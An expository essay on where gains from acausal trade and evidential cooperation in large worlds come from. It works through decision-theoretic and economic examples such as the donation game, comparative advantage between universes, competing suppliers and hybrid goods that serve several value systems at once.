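# Where the Gains from Acausal Trade Come From, and Which Value Systems Benefit

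## What a gain from acausal trade is

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact. They cannot exchange messages or goods, so each acts on what it can infer about the others' decisions. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and its setting comes from cosmology. If the universe is large enough, it probably holds many civilisations in separate regions, meaning parts of reality whose inhabitants can affect one another but nobody outside.

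Acausal trade takes two forms. In the reciprocal form, agents model or simulate one another, and each makes its help depend on the help it expects in return. In the correlational form, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents rely only on the similarity of their reasoning. An agent helps others' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere help its own. Treutlein (2023) built the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* and sees no principled distinction between the two forms.

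Philosophers dispute whether cooperation of this kind is rational. If it works, there is still the more economic question of what makes the cooperating agents better off than they would have been alone, and which of them benefit.

In ordinary trade, a grower hands over apples, a buyer hands over money, and each prefers what they now hold. Agents in separate regions can't hand anything over, so they can gain only if each cares about what exists in the other's region. Someone who wants there to be less suffering, for example, usually wants less of it anywhere, including places she will never see. If the inhabitants of a distant region relieve suffering there, the world is better by her values, even though she receives nothing and will never hear of it. Each party therefore trades by changing what it makes in its own region.

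*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) is the founding paper on ECL, which it calls multiverse-wide superrationality. It gives an example with two agents in different regions. The first cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. Reducing it further would add 1 unit to her utility, a measure of how well an outcome meets her values. If she instead spent the same effort founding a happy society that makes art and does science, she could add 100 units for agents elsewhere who also care about other things. The second agent cares mostly about art and about things being interesting. Her world is already full of interesting things, but it also has wars, loneliness and blood sports, which she could reduce with little loss to her own aims. If each agent takes the other's values into account, each gives up a little in her own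 region and gains much more in the other's.

### The donation game

The standard illustration of how such agents might cooperate is a game that Oesterheld adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. Sending C gives every other player $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. The players learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about such puzzles.

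If all twenty players send C, each receives $2 from each of the other nineteen, or $38. A lone defector would get $43, and a lone cooperator would get nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D, so twenty players who follow textbook game theory all send D and get $5 each.

Correlated agents might do better. They reason in similar ways, so each agent's decision is evidence about what the others will decide. A player who knows that the others think as she does should expect them to choose the same letter she does, so she can realistically get either $38 or $5. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) compared this to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get the same answer, though neither has influenced the other.

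In his own version, which he ran by post and telephone with twenty friends, each reply counted as a move in a separate two-person game against each of the other nineteen. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Together they collected $692 of the $1,140 that full cooperation would have paid.

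The gains come more from the payoffs than from the players' psychology. Suppose that sending C gave every other player 25 cents instead of $2. Universal cooperation would then pay each player nineteen times 25 cents, or $4.75, while universal defection would still pay $5, so perfectly correlated players would do better to defect. Correlation can help players reach a surplus only if the payoffs already make one possible.

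Oesterheld states the condition in general terms. Let a group of perfectly correlated agents each choose between producing some amount of utility for itself and producing another amount for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. On average every member is then a beneficiary *k* times over, so cooperation pays when

*k* × (benefit to each recipient) > (benefit forgone by the giver).

He assumes that all the agents face the same choice, that their utilities are comparable, and that helping one agent neither benefits nor harms the others. In the donation game, the left side of the inequality is $38 and the right side is $5. The organiser's money guarantees the inequality there. In a universe without an organiser, something about resources, production or values has to guarantee it.

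### The no-trade default

An agent's gain from acausal trade is how much better the outcome is, by that agent's own values, than the no-trade default, in which each agent pursues only its own values in its own region. In the donation game, each player gets $5 by default and gains another $33 if everyone cooperates.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same construction in *Moral Trade* (2015) for trades between people on Earth. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, and each thinks the result is better than what went before. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made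 possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He excludes trades that depend on other differences. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, each does good by their own moral standards, but the swap is possible because their needs differ, and they could have made it even if their moral views were identical.

Ord represents each available arrangement as a point on a graph, where each axis measures how good the arrangement is on one party's moral view. One point is the default, which is what happens if the two parties don't trade. They could freely agree only to points that are better than the default on both axes. A point's distance from the default along a party's axis is that party's "moral surplus".

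The gain from a trade has to be measured against the default, which is what each party would have done without the trade. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria has paid 1 per cent of her income for nothing, a problem Ord discusses as counterfactual trust. The same holds between regions. If a distant civilisation would have abolished suffering for its own reasons, that is good news for a suffering reducer but not a gain from trade. An agent therefore has less to gain from trade if others already serve its values by default.

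Unlike Victoria and Paul, who can discuss their arrangement once a year, agents in separate regions never negotiate, so they have no talks that could break down. Treutlein therefore treats which default to use, called the disagreement point in bargaining theory, as an open problem. The natural candidate in his model is the outcome in which every agent optimises for its own values in its own region and ignores everyone else.

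Measuring each gain on the agent's own scale also avoids comparing utilities across minds, which is notoriously hard. The example of the suffering reducer relied on such a comparison when it set 1 unit of her utility against 100 units of other people's. But both agents gain as long as the suffering reducer loses less at home than she gains abroad, measured on her own scale, and the same is true of the art lover on hers. Comparisons between agents come in only later, with the question of how they should share a surplus, for example by all maximising one weighted sum of their utility functions.

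### Adding up the regions

What happens in one region cannot alter what happens in another, and this allows a simple way of writing down what an agent receives. Take two agents, each in charge of one region. Let *a*₁ be what agent 1 does in region 1 and *a*₂ what agent 2 does in region 2. Agent 1's utility is then

*u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *u*₁₁(*a*₁) + *u*₁₂(*a*₂),

where *u*₁₁ is what region 1 contributes to agent 1's values and *u*₁₂ is what region 2 contributes. With more regions the sum has more terms. Treutlein calls utility functions of this form additively separable.

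This would be a poor assumption for people who share a planet. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the value of swerving depends on whether the other driver swerves. Oesterheld points out that agents without causal contact don't affect each other in this way. The art lover can relieve suffering in her region without knowing what others are doing, and the relief counts for the same amount whatever they do. This independence matters in practice, since a plan whose parts depend on one another can go badly wrong when the people carrying it out cannot talk.

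Even when regions don't interact, a person's values may not be additive across them, because the value of something in one region can depend on what exists in others. For example, if someone wants a theorem to have at least one proof somewhere in the multiverse and has no use for a second, the value they place on a proof here depends on whether one exists elsewhere. A similar dependence arises for someone who cares about average happiness across all regions. A total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone everywhere, fits the additive form exactly.

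Once utility takes this form, agent 1's gain falls into two parts. Write *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the defaults:

gain₁ = [*u*₁₁(*a*₁) − *u*₁₁(*d*₁)] + [*u*₁₂(*a*₂) − *u*₁₂(*d*₂)].

The first bracket is the change in agent 1's own region. It cannot be positive, since *d*₁ was already the best agent 1 could do for itself there. The second bracket is the change in other regions, so any benefit has to come from it. In the donation game, the first bracket is −$5 and the second, summed over nineteen other players, is +$38. An agent who cares about nothing outside its own region has a second bracket of zero and cannot gain. With three or more regions, an agent's benefit need not come from the agents it helped. For example, the first agent may help the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

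The size of the brackets depends on how utility responds to quantity. With linear values, every unit of a good adds the same utility, so the billionth happy life counts as much as the first. With diminishing returns, each further unit adds less than the one before. In one of Treutlein's examples, an agent, Bob, gets √(2*x*) units of utility from *x* units of resources spent on his values in a region. The first unit of resources brings him about 1.41 units of utility, the second 0.59 and the third 0.45.

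Bob's utility function still fits the additive form, because it takes the square root within each region and then adds the results. A utility function with diminishing returns to the total across all regions does not fit, because the value of one more unit in one region would depend on how much of the good exists in the others.

### Why different values are not enough

Agents who want different things may still have nothing to trade. Oesterheld's thought experiment, the Maximizer Monarchs, gives an example. A multiverse consists of two universes. A queen rules one and wants only as many paperclips as possible; a king rules the other and wants only as many staples as possible. Each knows that the other exists and that they use the same decision algorithm. Each has 100 tons of steel, and neither can turn paperclips into staples or vice versa.

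By default the queen makes 100 tons of paperclips and the king makes 100 tons of staples. Suppose instead that the queen devotes *s* of her tons to staples and the king devotes *t* of his to paperclips. The multiverse then contains 100 − *s* + *t* tons of paperclips and 100 + *s* − *t* tons of staples. The queen gains *t* − *s* and the king gains *s* − *t*, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If they exchange equal amounts, whether 30 tons or all 100, neither gains anything. The monarchs are otherwise ideally suited to acausal cooperation, since their values extend across universes and their reasoning matches perfectly, but no exchange can make both of them better off.

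The result does not depend on the two products being equally easy to make. Suppose that in both universes a ton of steel yields either one crate of paperclips or three crates of staples. If the queen uses a ton of her steel to make staples for the king, she gives up one crate of paperclips and he gains three crates of staples. When he uses a ton of his steel to make paperclips for her in return, he gives up three crates of staples and she gains one crate of paperclips, so both end up where they started. The same holds if the queen wants paperclips more strongly than the king wants staples, because her gain and loss are both in paperclips and his are both in staples.

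Treutlein shows that, in the additive case with smooth trade-offs, gains are possible whenever the rate at which one agent can convert its own utility into another's differs from the rate at which the other can convert it back. Each agent can then shift its production so that it gives up little of its own utility while adding much to the other's. The monarchs' rates are the same at every point, so no shift helps both.

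Oesterheld expects zero-sum interactions like this one to be rare, because a given resource will usually suit one goal better than another. The research organisation Forethought, in *Convergence and Compromise*, is less hopeful about an important class of views, those that are linear in resources and give distant goods full weight. It considers mutual gains between such views especially unlikely, at least where each implies a highly specific best use of resources. The paperclip queen and the staple king fit that description, and so might two civilisations that each want to fill the galaxies with a different kind of mind.

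Trade could produce a surplus if the monarchs' situation differed in any of four ways. First, the queen's steel might be better suited to staples and the king's to paperclips, which would give each a comparative advantage in making what the other wants. Second, their goals might be compatible. No object is both a good paperclip and a good staple, but Oesterheld notes that the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous, so a single use of resources may serve two value systems.

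The agents might also share a minor goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who care most about private goods and somewhat about a common cause such as poverty reduction. They can all be better off if they all switch their spending to the cause. Finally, the agents might face diminishing returns. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) plots the possible outcomes for two value systems as a curve that bows outward when each side can satisfy its most important concerns first and give way on the rest. The suffering reducer and the art lover were in that position because each had already done at home most of what she cared about.

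## Specialisation between regions that produce different things well

The paperclip queen and the staple king had nothing to trade because steel could be turned into paperclips and staples at the same rates in both universes. If the rates had differed, each monarch might have done more good by making the product the other wanted.

Economists call this kind of difference comparative advantage. Econlib's *Benefits of Trade and Comparative Advantage* says a person has a comparative advantage in producing something if he can produce it at a lower cost than anyone else, where the cost is whatever else he could have made with the same time and materials. Someone with no skill at a task can therefore have a comparative advantage in it if he gives up less than other people do by spending his time on it.

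In April 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman argued, in a post on the forum LessWrong, that comparative advantage between universes is the most important source of gains from acausal trade. His example is an agent whose values are linear, at least beyond some low threshold, and who can best serve them in this universe by making "widgets". One day the agent may be able to send self-replicating probes to distant galaxies and turn its share of them into widgets, but the physics of this universe may be poorly suited to making them. In another universe, perhaps one without atoms, the same effort might produce so many widgets that writing the number would require new notation, or it might produce some other structure that serves the agent's values far better. Meanwhile, this universe may be unusually good for making "diamonds", which agents in other universes want but this agent does not.

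Stein-Perlman concludes that each universe should produce whatever it is relatively best at producing. A technologically mature civilisation would simulate other universes to find out what the participants in acausal trade value, work out which of those things it could make most efficiently compared with everyone else, and fill its galaxies with them. The agents who want its goods need not make anything it values, since it can earn credit with one group and spend it with another. Stein-Perlman compares making the goods one values most at home to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. He expects that if most agents get acausal trade right, this universe will consist mostly of "diamonds", a placeholder for whatever it is relatively best at producing.

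### A tenfold gain

An invented example shows how large the gains could be. Two regions have 100 units of resources each. A unit can produce either 1 widget or 10 diamonds in region 1, and either 10 widgets or 1 diamond in region 2. The agent in region 1 wants only widgets, and the agent in region 2 wants only diamonds. Each values its good linearly, wherever it exists.

Without trade, the widget-lover makes 100 widgets and the diamond-lover makes 100 diamonds. If each makes what the other wants, region 1 produces 1,000 diamonds and region 2 produces 1,000 widgets, so each agent gets 1,000 of the good it values instead of 100. For each unit of resources they redirect, the widget-lover makes 10 diamonds instead of 1 widget, and the diamond-lover makes 10 widgets instead of 1 diamond. These rates stay the same however much they redirect, so they do best to redirect everything. If each split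 its resources evenly between the two goods, each would get 550 of the good it values.

If the 10 were a million, the gain would be a millionfold, which is the sense in which Stein-Perlman calls the gains astronomical. These figures assume that the agent's utility is linear in the total number of widgets. An agent whose utility rises with the square root of that number would find ten times as many widgets only about 3.2 times as good, and a million times as many only a thousand times as good.

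Forethought's work on moral public goods expresses doubts about trade between linear values. In its most favourable case, each party gets 99.999 per cent of the value it could possibly get from two galaxies, which only doubles its value. This result assumes that the second galaxy is no better for either party than the first. In the widget example, the other region is ten times as good for each agent as its own, so each could get at most 1,100, or eleven times the default. Forethought's numerical model also excludes comparative advantage, because it prices every good at $1.

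*Acausal Trade*, a reference page on LessWrong, applies the same idea to raw resources in a toy case. One agent's goals need mostly time, another's need mostly space, and neither knows in advance which kind of environment it will run in. If the agent that needs time finds itself in a space-rich environment, it can do little for its own goals but a great deal for the other agent's. It may therefore run the other agent's program there, expecting the other to do the same for it in a time-rich environment.

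### Poor regions

In the first example, each region was good at something. If an agent's region were worse at producing everything, what the agent could offer is less clear. *Acausal Trade* lists this as a limitation, because the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

Suppose that a unit of resources makes 1 widget or 2 diamonds in region 1, and 10 of either in region 2. Each region again has 100 units, with the widget-lover in region 1 and the diamond-lover in region 2. Without trade, the widget-lover makes 100 widgets and the diamond-lover makes 1,000 diamonds. Region 2 is ten times as productive for widgets and five times as productive for diamonds, so the diamond-lover seems to have nothing to gain from trade.

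The costs are different, though. In region 1 a widget costs 2 diamonds, and in region 2 it costs only 1. The widget-lover can therefore turn all her resources into diamonds, 200 of them, and the diamond-lover can spend some of his on widgets. What each of them gets depends on how much he spends:

| Units spent on widgets in region 2 | Widgets in total | Diamonds in total |
|---|---|---|
| None (no trade) | 100 | 1,000 |
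| 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 150 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

If he spends 20 units, the widget-lover doubles her total from 100 to 200 and he still has his 1,000 diamonds. If he spends 10, he gets the whole gain. If he spends an amount in between, both are better off than without trade.

So a region can be worse at everything and still be a useful place to make something. But if the region is small, the gains are small too. If region 1 had a single unit of resources, the widget-lover could make only 2 diamonds there, and the diamond-lover could gain at most 1 diamond on top of his 1,000. That might not be worth the effort of working out what she wants.

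Stein-Perlman suggests that perhaps a tenth of universes are dramatically better than the rest at producing most goods. The other nine-tenths could still supply things that some agents may want, such as an entire small universe arranged in a particular way, or one small structure placed in many universes. They would give up little other production by doing so.

### When agents already do best at their own goals

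Both examples put the agents in the wrong places for what they value. If the two agents in the first example swapped regions, the widget-lover would live where widgets are easy to make, and the diamond-lover where diamonds are. Each would make 1,000 of the good it values by default. If each spent one unit of resources on the other's good instead, each would lose 10 of the good it values and gain 1.

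The rates of conversion still differ between the regions as much as before. In Treutlein's model, where trade-offs are smooth, that would be enough for a gain, because an agent that has pursued only its own goals can begin to help others while giving up almost nothing. With constant rates, the first unit of help requires as large a sacrifice as any later one. Both agents could gain only if region 2 put more resources into widgets and region 1 put more into diamonds, but each region already uses all its resources that way.

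Oesterheld makes a similar point with the Ever-improving Maximizer Monarchs, a sequel to his stationery story. The queen and king again have 100 tons of steel each, but now each becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make. CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets* describes the same pattern in firms, which have economies of scale if, for example, doubling their inputs triples their output. If that held for the monarchs and 100 tons of steel made 90 crates, 50 tons would make only 30. Two monarchs who each divided their steel equally would together produce 60 crates of paperclips and 60 of staples, whereas they would produce 90 of each if each specialised in one product. But they already specialised when each ignored the other, so cooperation adds nothing.

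Agents may often be better at producing what they themselves value. Oesterheld points out that motivation and experience could make the queen better at paperclips and the king better at staples from the outset. Knowledge matters too, because an agent who is unsure what a distant agent values will be worse at providing it. His extreme case is a civilisation of the best mathematicians in the multiverse, who want only to discover new and interesting mathematics. A discovery is worth nothing to them if one of them has already made it. Other agents can do little for them, since the mathematicians will probably find most of what anyone else could offer.

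Even so, Oesterheld does not expect agents to have strong comparative advantages at their own goals, at least at present. People with very different moral aims tend to pursue the same means, such as money and political influence, which they can then use for almost anything. He gives the example of Donald Trump, who spent much of his life building personal wealth and then used the money and fame to become president.

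This reply makes it easier to see how agents could help one another, but it gives little support to the claim that specialisation produces most of the surplus. If money could serve every goal equally well in every region, all the conversion rates would be the same and the agents would be in the same position as the original monarchs. Oesterheld himself thinks that generic resources are a reason for agents to pursue several goals at once, whereas Stein-Perlman expects most of a universe to go to one kind of good. Oesterheld may be right about the period when a civilisation is still accumulating money and knowledge and can leave open what these are for, and Stein-Perlman about the later period when it is filling galaxies and has to choose a final product.

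Oesterheld allows for gains from specialisation when agents' advantages do not closely match their goals. His example is a group of agents who each want knowledge, fun, happiness and technology. They might all do better if one concentrated on knowledge, another on fun, and so on, than if each pursued all four in its own region.

The size of the gains depends heavily on how often values and regions fail to match. In the first example, no widget-lovers lived where widgets are easy to make. Suppose instead that there are four regions, each with 100 units of resources, and the production rates from that example still apply. Two regions are good for widgets, and a widget-lover controls one and a diamond-lover the other. The other two are good for diamonds and are divided the same way. By default, the widget-lover in a widget-friendly region makes 1,000 widgets and the one in a diamond-friendly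 region makes 100, for a total of 1,100. With complete specialisation, both widget-friendly regions make widgets, and the total is 2,000.

That is an improvement of about 82 per cent for every widget-lover, since each counts widgets everywhere, but it is far from tenfold. Making the regions more different hardly helps. Even if the better region for a good were a billion times as productive as the worse one, the total would still less than double, because most of the possible widgets would exist without any trade. In general, suppose there are *n* value systems and *n* kinds of region, with each kind of region *k* times as good for one system's favourite good as for any other. If every combination of values and region is equally common, complete specialisation multiplies each system's total by

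*nk* / (*k* + *n* − 1).

The gain never exceeds *n*, however large *k* becomes. A hundredfold gain would therefore take more than a hundred value systems, and an astronomical gain an astronomical number. Fewer value systems could produce gains this large if agents seldom arise in the regions that suit their values, for example if the universes with the best physics for widgets could not produce widget-lovers. Stein-Perlman's claim that the gains are astronomical therefore depends on how values are distributed across universes as well as on how much the universes differ.

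### Competition between suppliers

An agent who can make something that others want very much may still gain little by making it. In Stein-Perlman's example, a buyer called Alice places a high value on having one particular QR code somewhere in a given universe. The code takes almost no resources to make, and an agent in that universe might hope to receive a great deal of whatever Alice can produce in return. But other acausal traders in the same universe could make the code just as easily, and each would accept slightly less than the others rather than lose the deal. Competition therefore reduces what the maker receives until it only just covers the resources used to make the code.

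If the code takes 1 unit of resources to supply and Alice would give up 1,000 units to have it, the trade creates a surplus of 999 units, whether there is one supplier or two. A lone supplier could ask for nearly all of the surplus. Two competing suppliers would bid each other down to about 1 unit, leaving nearly all of it to Alice.

John Wentworth describes the other extreme in *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*. Inland farmers in earlier centuries needed salt to preserve food, and many had no local source. Because boats carried salt far more cheaply than carts, a government that controlled a major river could monopolise the trade and charge very high prices. The gains from trade depended on the salt works' comparative advantage in producing salt, but control of the river determined who received them.

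The same applies to the widget-lover in the poor region in the second example. If many widget-lovers in regions like hers competed to trade with one diamond-lover, each would have to offer nearly 2 diamonds per widget. At a rate of 2, she would give 200 diamonds for 100 widgets, the same number of widgets she would have had without trade. An agent therefore does best if its region is good at making something that few other regions can make as efficiently.

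This argument requires suppliers to decide independently, which is doubtful in the correlational form of acausal trade. If all the suppliers reason alike, one who decides to undercut the others has evidence that they will undercut him too. He may then have reason to hold out for better terms, much as the players in the donation game have reason to send C.

### One shared aim instead of a market

Agents could all adopt a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, and each maximise it in its own region. This might be simpler than bartering at prices. Stein-Perlman concedes that the market picture would then fit badly and that comparative advantage may not matter, especially if the combined function is roughly linear.

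Wentworth argues that comparative advantage is a principle of optimisation, which applies wherever someone wants to produce as much as possible from limited resources. He imagines a dictator who owns all the industry on a small archipelago and wants as much construction as possible. An embargo rules out imports, so somebody must grow bananas to feed the builders. The dictator does best to assign this work to the people and islands with the greatest comparative advantage in it, even though nobody trades anything.

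In an efficient plan, every good has an implicit price, which reflects what the whole system gives up to make one more unit of it. Each producer should make the good that gives the highest total value at those prices. Suppose apples are worth 1, oranges 2 and bananas 3, and a grower can use a plot to produce 1 apple, 1 orange or a quarter of a banana. The plot yields a value of 1 in apples, 2 in oranges or 0.75 in bananas, so he should grow oranges, even though bananas have the highest price. The weights in a compromise utility function serve the same purpose as these prices.

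This works well in the first widget example. Region 1 can add 1 widget or 10 diamonds to the total, and region 2 can add 10 widgets or 1 diamond. As long as neither good has more than ten times the weight of the other, anyone maximising the sum would make diamonds in region 1 and widgets in region 2. Both agents reach 1,000 without working out an exchange rate.

The second example shows what is right about the concession. Region 2 can make 10 widgets or 10 diamonds per unit of resources, so its use depends on which good has the larger weight. If widgets have slightly more weight, region 2 makes only widgets while region 1 still makes diamonds. The outcome is 1,000 widgets and 200 diamonds, which leaves the diamond-lover far worse off than the default of 1,000 diamonds. If diamonds have slightly more weight, both regions make only diamonds. Both agents can gain only if the weights are exactly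 equal. Even then, the weighted sum is the same however region 2 divides its resources, so maximising it gives the diamond-lover no reason to choose spending between 10 and 20 units on widgets over any other amount.

Comparative advantage still determines which region should make a good if only one of them makes it, but it does not ensure that anyone makes the good or that every participant gains, as each would in a voluntary exchange. Treutlein proves that every efficient compromise maximises some common weighted sum of utilities. However, he argues against choosing the weights by rescaling everyone's utility functions to make them comparable, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers to choose the outcome directly. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default. Under this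 solution, the diamond-lover in the second example spends 15 units on widgets, and the agents end up with 150 widgets and 1,050 diamonds, a gain of 50 each.

### How much regions differ

Stein-Perlman asked several experts about his thesis and published their off-the-cuff replies. One of the experts, Anthony DiGiovanni, doubts that ECL should guide what humans or early AI systems do (DiGiovanni 2025, *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*). But his impression was that people working on acausal trade already knew of the thesis and agreed with it. At the least, he thought, they accepted that one should make what one is comparatively best at unless other economic considerations justify doing otherwise.

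His scepticism nevertheless bears on how large the gains from specialisation could be in the correlational form of acausal trade. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more with others who share their values than with those who don't. If that is right, most of a widget-lover's correlated partners are other widget-lovers, who have no use for the diamonds her region is good at producing.

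Another expert, Emery Cooper, found it plausible that universes with different laws of physics would have strong comparative advantages and should specialise a good deal. By contrast, distant galaxies under the same laws contain much the same matter and energy, so their civilisations could probably make most things about equally efficiently. Differences between them would come mainly from history, such as what each civilisation already knows and has built. Production differs most between universes with different physics, but minds in such universes may also reason less alike, which would weaken the correlation that ECL relies on. Agents who could simulate one another would depend less on reasoning alike.

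Cooper also expected compromise goods, which serve several value systems at once, to matter a lot. Many values concern groups of complex minds, so they are partly compatible, and some of the same resources can help satisfy several of them. Stein-Perlman thinks such goods matter less than specialisation, and doubts that they can do much for agents with rigid aims, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness.

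## Goods that satisfy several value systems at once

Agents can gain from trade even if every region is equally good at making everything, as long as a single product can satisfy several agents. The paperclip queen and the staple king had no such product. Stuart Armstrong, whose 2017 series on acausal trade supplied some of the examples in Treutlein's model, describes two agents who do. One likes staples and the other likes green objects, so they both make green staples. Each gives up almost nothing in its own region and gains nearly everything the other region produces.

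A hybrid good is a single product that satisfies two value systems at once. This works when their utility functions are what Armstrong calls independent, meaning that increasing one barely reduces the other. He points out that independence is not transitive. Wanting staples is independent of wanting green things and of wanting blue things, but those two wants are not independent of each other, because the same surface can't be both green and blue.

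All three agents can still gain. Suppose each has resources for 100 objects. By default they make 100 staples, 100 green objects and 100 blue objects. If they all make staples instead, half green and half blue, there are 300 staples, 150 of them green and 150 blue. The green-lover and the blue-lover couldn't have helped each other on their own. They gain only because the third agent doesn't care about colour. Armstrong thinks there may be families of mutually independent values, which agents could pursue together.

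Human values offer less artificial examples, such as Oesterheld's society whose citizens are both happy and virtuous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use of resources on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For instance, if one party cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings with a great deal of both.

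Views that sound alike may be harder to combine than views that sound different. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think spiritual worship is important but disagree about which deity to worship, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship can serve both deities, so Annie and Bob probably have less to gain from trading with each other than from trading with Claudia.

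### How much a hybrid can add

Suppose that *N* value systems hold equal resources, that all regions are equally productive, and that every value system is linear. By default, each spends its resources on its favourite good and gets 1 unit of value from them, and it gets nothing from what the others make. Now suppose that everyone makes a hybrid instead. For each value system, a unit of resources spent on the hybrid yields a fraction *h* of what it would yield if spent on that system's favourite good. Each value system then gets *h* from each of the *N* shares of resources, so trade multiplies its value by

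*N* × *h*.

Trade is therefore beneficial only if *h* is greater than 1/*N*. With two value systems, the hybrid must be more than half as good for each system as that system's favourite good. If *h* is 0.9, each gets 1.8 times what it had by default, and even a perfect hybrid would only double its value. With a hundred value systems, the hybrid can be much worse. If *h* is 0.05, the hybrid is 95 per cent worse for each system than its favourite good, but it receives a hundred times as much spending, so each system gets five times the default. With a still smaller *h* and a very large *N*, the hybrid becomes a consensus good, which many agents value a little.

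The potential gains depend on the number of value systems, not the number of agents. If a thousand agents are evenly divided between two value systems, no agent can more than double the value it gets, because half of all resources already go to its favourite good.

A hybrid may also suit one party better than another. Suppose it achieves 0.9 of the best result for one value system and 0.4 for the other. If both parties made only the hybrid, the first would get 1.8 times its default and the second only 0.8 times. If they instead spent 70 per cent of all resources on the hybrid and the rest on the second system's favourite good, the first would get 1.26 times its default and the second 1.16 times. Some mixture of this kind benefits everyone whenever the fractions add up to more than 1. An even mix of paperclips and staples gives each monarch 0.5 of the best result, which adds up to exactly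 1, so neither monarch gains.

A good hybrid can also make coordination easier, because when one hybrid is clearly the best thing to make, everyone can simply make it. Without such a clear choice, agents who aim for the same compromise may choose actions that don't fit together. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can each create 1 unit of utility and divide it between them in any way, including giving one a negative amount. Each can get a total of 1, compared with a default of 0, if both split their unit evenly or if both give themselves 2 and the other −1. But if one splits evenly and the other follows the selfish plan, the first gets −0.5 and the second 2.5, so the first is worse off than without any compromise. Treutlein proves that this mismatch cannot occur if the set of achievable outcomes has no flat edges, because only one combination of actions then produces the chosen compromise.

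The *N* × *h* formula assumes that agents produce nothing of value to one another by default, which is doubtful when their values fit together well. Someone who builds a happy society without aiming for virtue may still end up with fairly virtuous citizens. Suppose that each of two parties builds its favourite society, and that each finds the other's society half as good as its own. Each then starts with 1.5 units of value instead of 1, and a hybrid with *h* = 0.9 raises this to 1.8, a gain of 20 per cent instead of 80. If the fraction were 0.85 instead of half, each would start with 1.85, and switching to the hybrid would make both worse off. Treutlein describes the same limit geometrically, noting that barely any trade is possible if the efficient compromises lie very close to the default.

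Hybrids therefore add the most value when combining two aims takes few resources but nobody would do it by accident. Green staples are a good example if staples are normally grey.

### Why hybrids for many value systems are hard to find

Two parties can often find a hybrid good that suits both by adjusting what each already wants to build. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes someone who values pleasure and someone who values freedom, each controlling a galaxy. The first could make a blissful society freer while losing little pleasure, and the second could make a free society more pleasant while losing little freedom. A hundredfold gain, however, would require a single good that is nearly the best possible for each of a hundred value systems. Forethought doubts that such a good exists in most cases.

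This is a strong reason to doubt hundredfold gains, but smaller gains require much less. A hybrid that achieved a tenth of the best result for each of a hundred value systems would still make them all ten times better off. The size of the gain depends on how quickly *h* falls as more value systems join.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, gives a reason to think it falls quickly. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds separately to the total value, so the best outcome repeats the most efficient arrangement as many times as possible. This might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The essay argues that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning a few uses are far better than almost all others. A design that is excellent on one view would then probably be poor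 on another.

The essay also considers a model in which the value of a life is the product of several factors, so a low score on any one of them makes the total low. If a hybrid reached 90 per cent of the best level on each of ten such factors, it would achieve only about 35 per cent of the best result, and two traders would do better to pursue their own ideals separately.

Losses of this kind limit the number of parties. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one value system alone can reach its best result, and each additional value system reduces *h* by a tenth for everyone. Two value systems would each get 1.8 times the default. The multiplier would peak at just under 3.9 with nine or ten value systems, and with 35 or more, everyone would be worse off than without trade. A hundred value systems would do best to split into small groups, each with its own hybrid.

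But fat tails imply only that good designs are rare, and rare features can be easy to combine. If one object in a thousand is a staple and one in a thousand is green, perhaps only one in a million is a green staple, yet anyone who can make staples and has green paint can make one. Satisfying several value systems with one good is harder when they require incompatible versions of the same feature, or when satisfying several takes many more resources than satisfying one.

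The value of a hybrid also depends on how much a value system loses when a product meets most but not all of its demands. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that human values are fragile in this respect. A future designed by someone who understood almost all of them but left out boredom might consist of one ideal experience, repeated for ever. Oesterheld agrees that such a future would miss something important, but considers it much better than one full of uncompensated suffering. He admits that this judgement may reflect his own values, which prioritise preventing suffering. If he is right, a hybrid can leave out parts of what an agent wants and still be worth a good deal to that agent, whereas on Yudkowsky's view leaving out even one part could reduce *h* almost to zero.

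### Whether rigid maximisers can compromise

In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman distinguishes compromise involving flexible preferences, which a wide variety of goods can satisfy, from compromise involving rigid aims, such as maximising paperclips or happiness. Someone with flexible preferences might dislike suffering and want all sentient beings to have somewhat happy and meaningful lives, without needing the lives to be extremely happy or the beings to be numerous. Many possible societies would satisfy this person, including some that other agents designed mainly for their own purposes. Stein-Perlman's doubts about compromise goods concern rigid aims. These doubts rest on intuition, and he notes that others have the opposite intuition.

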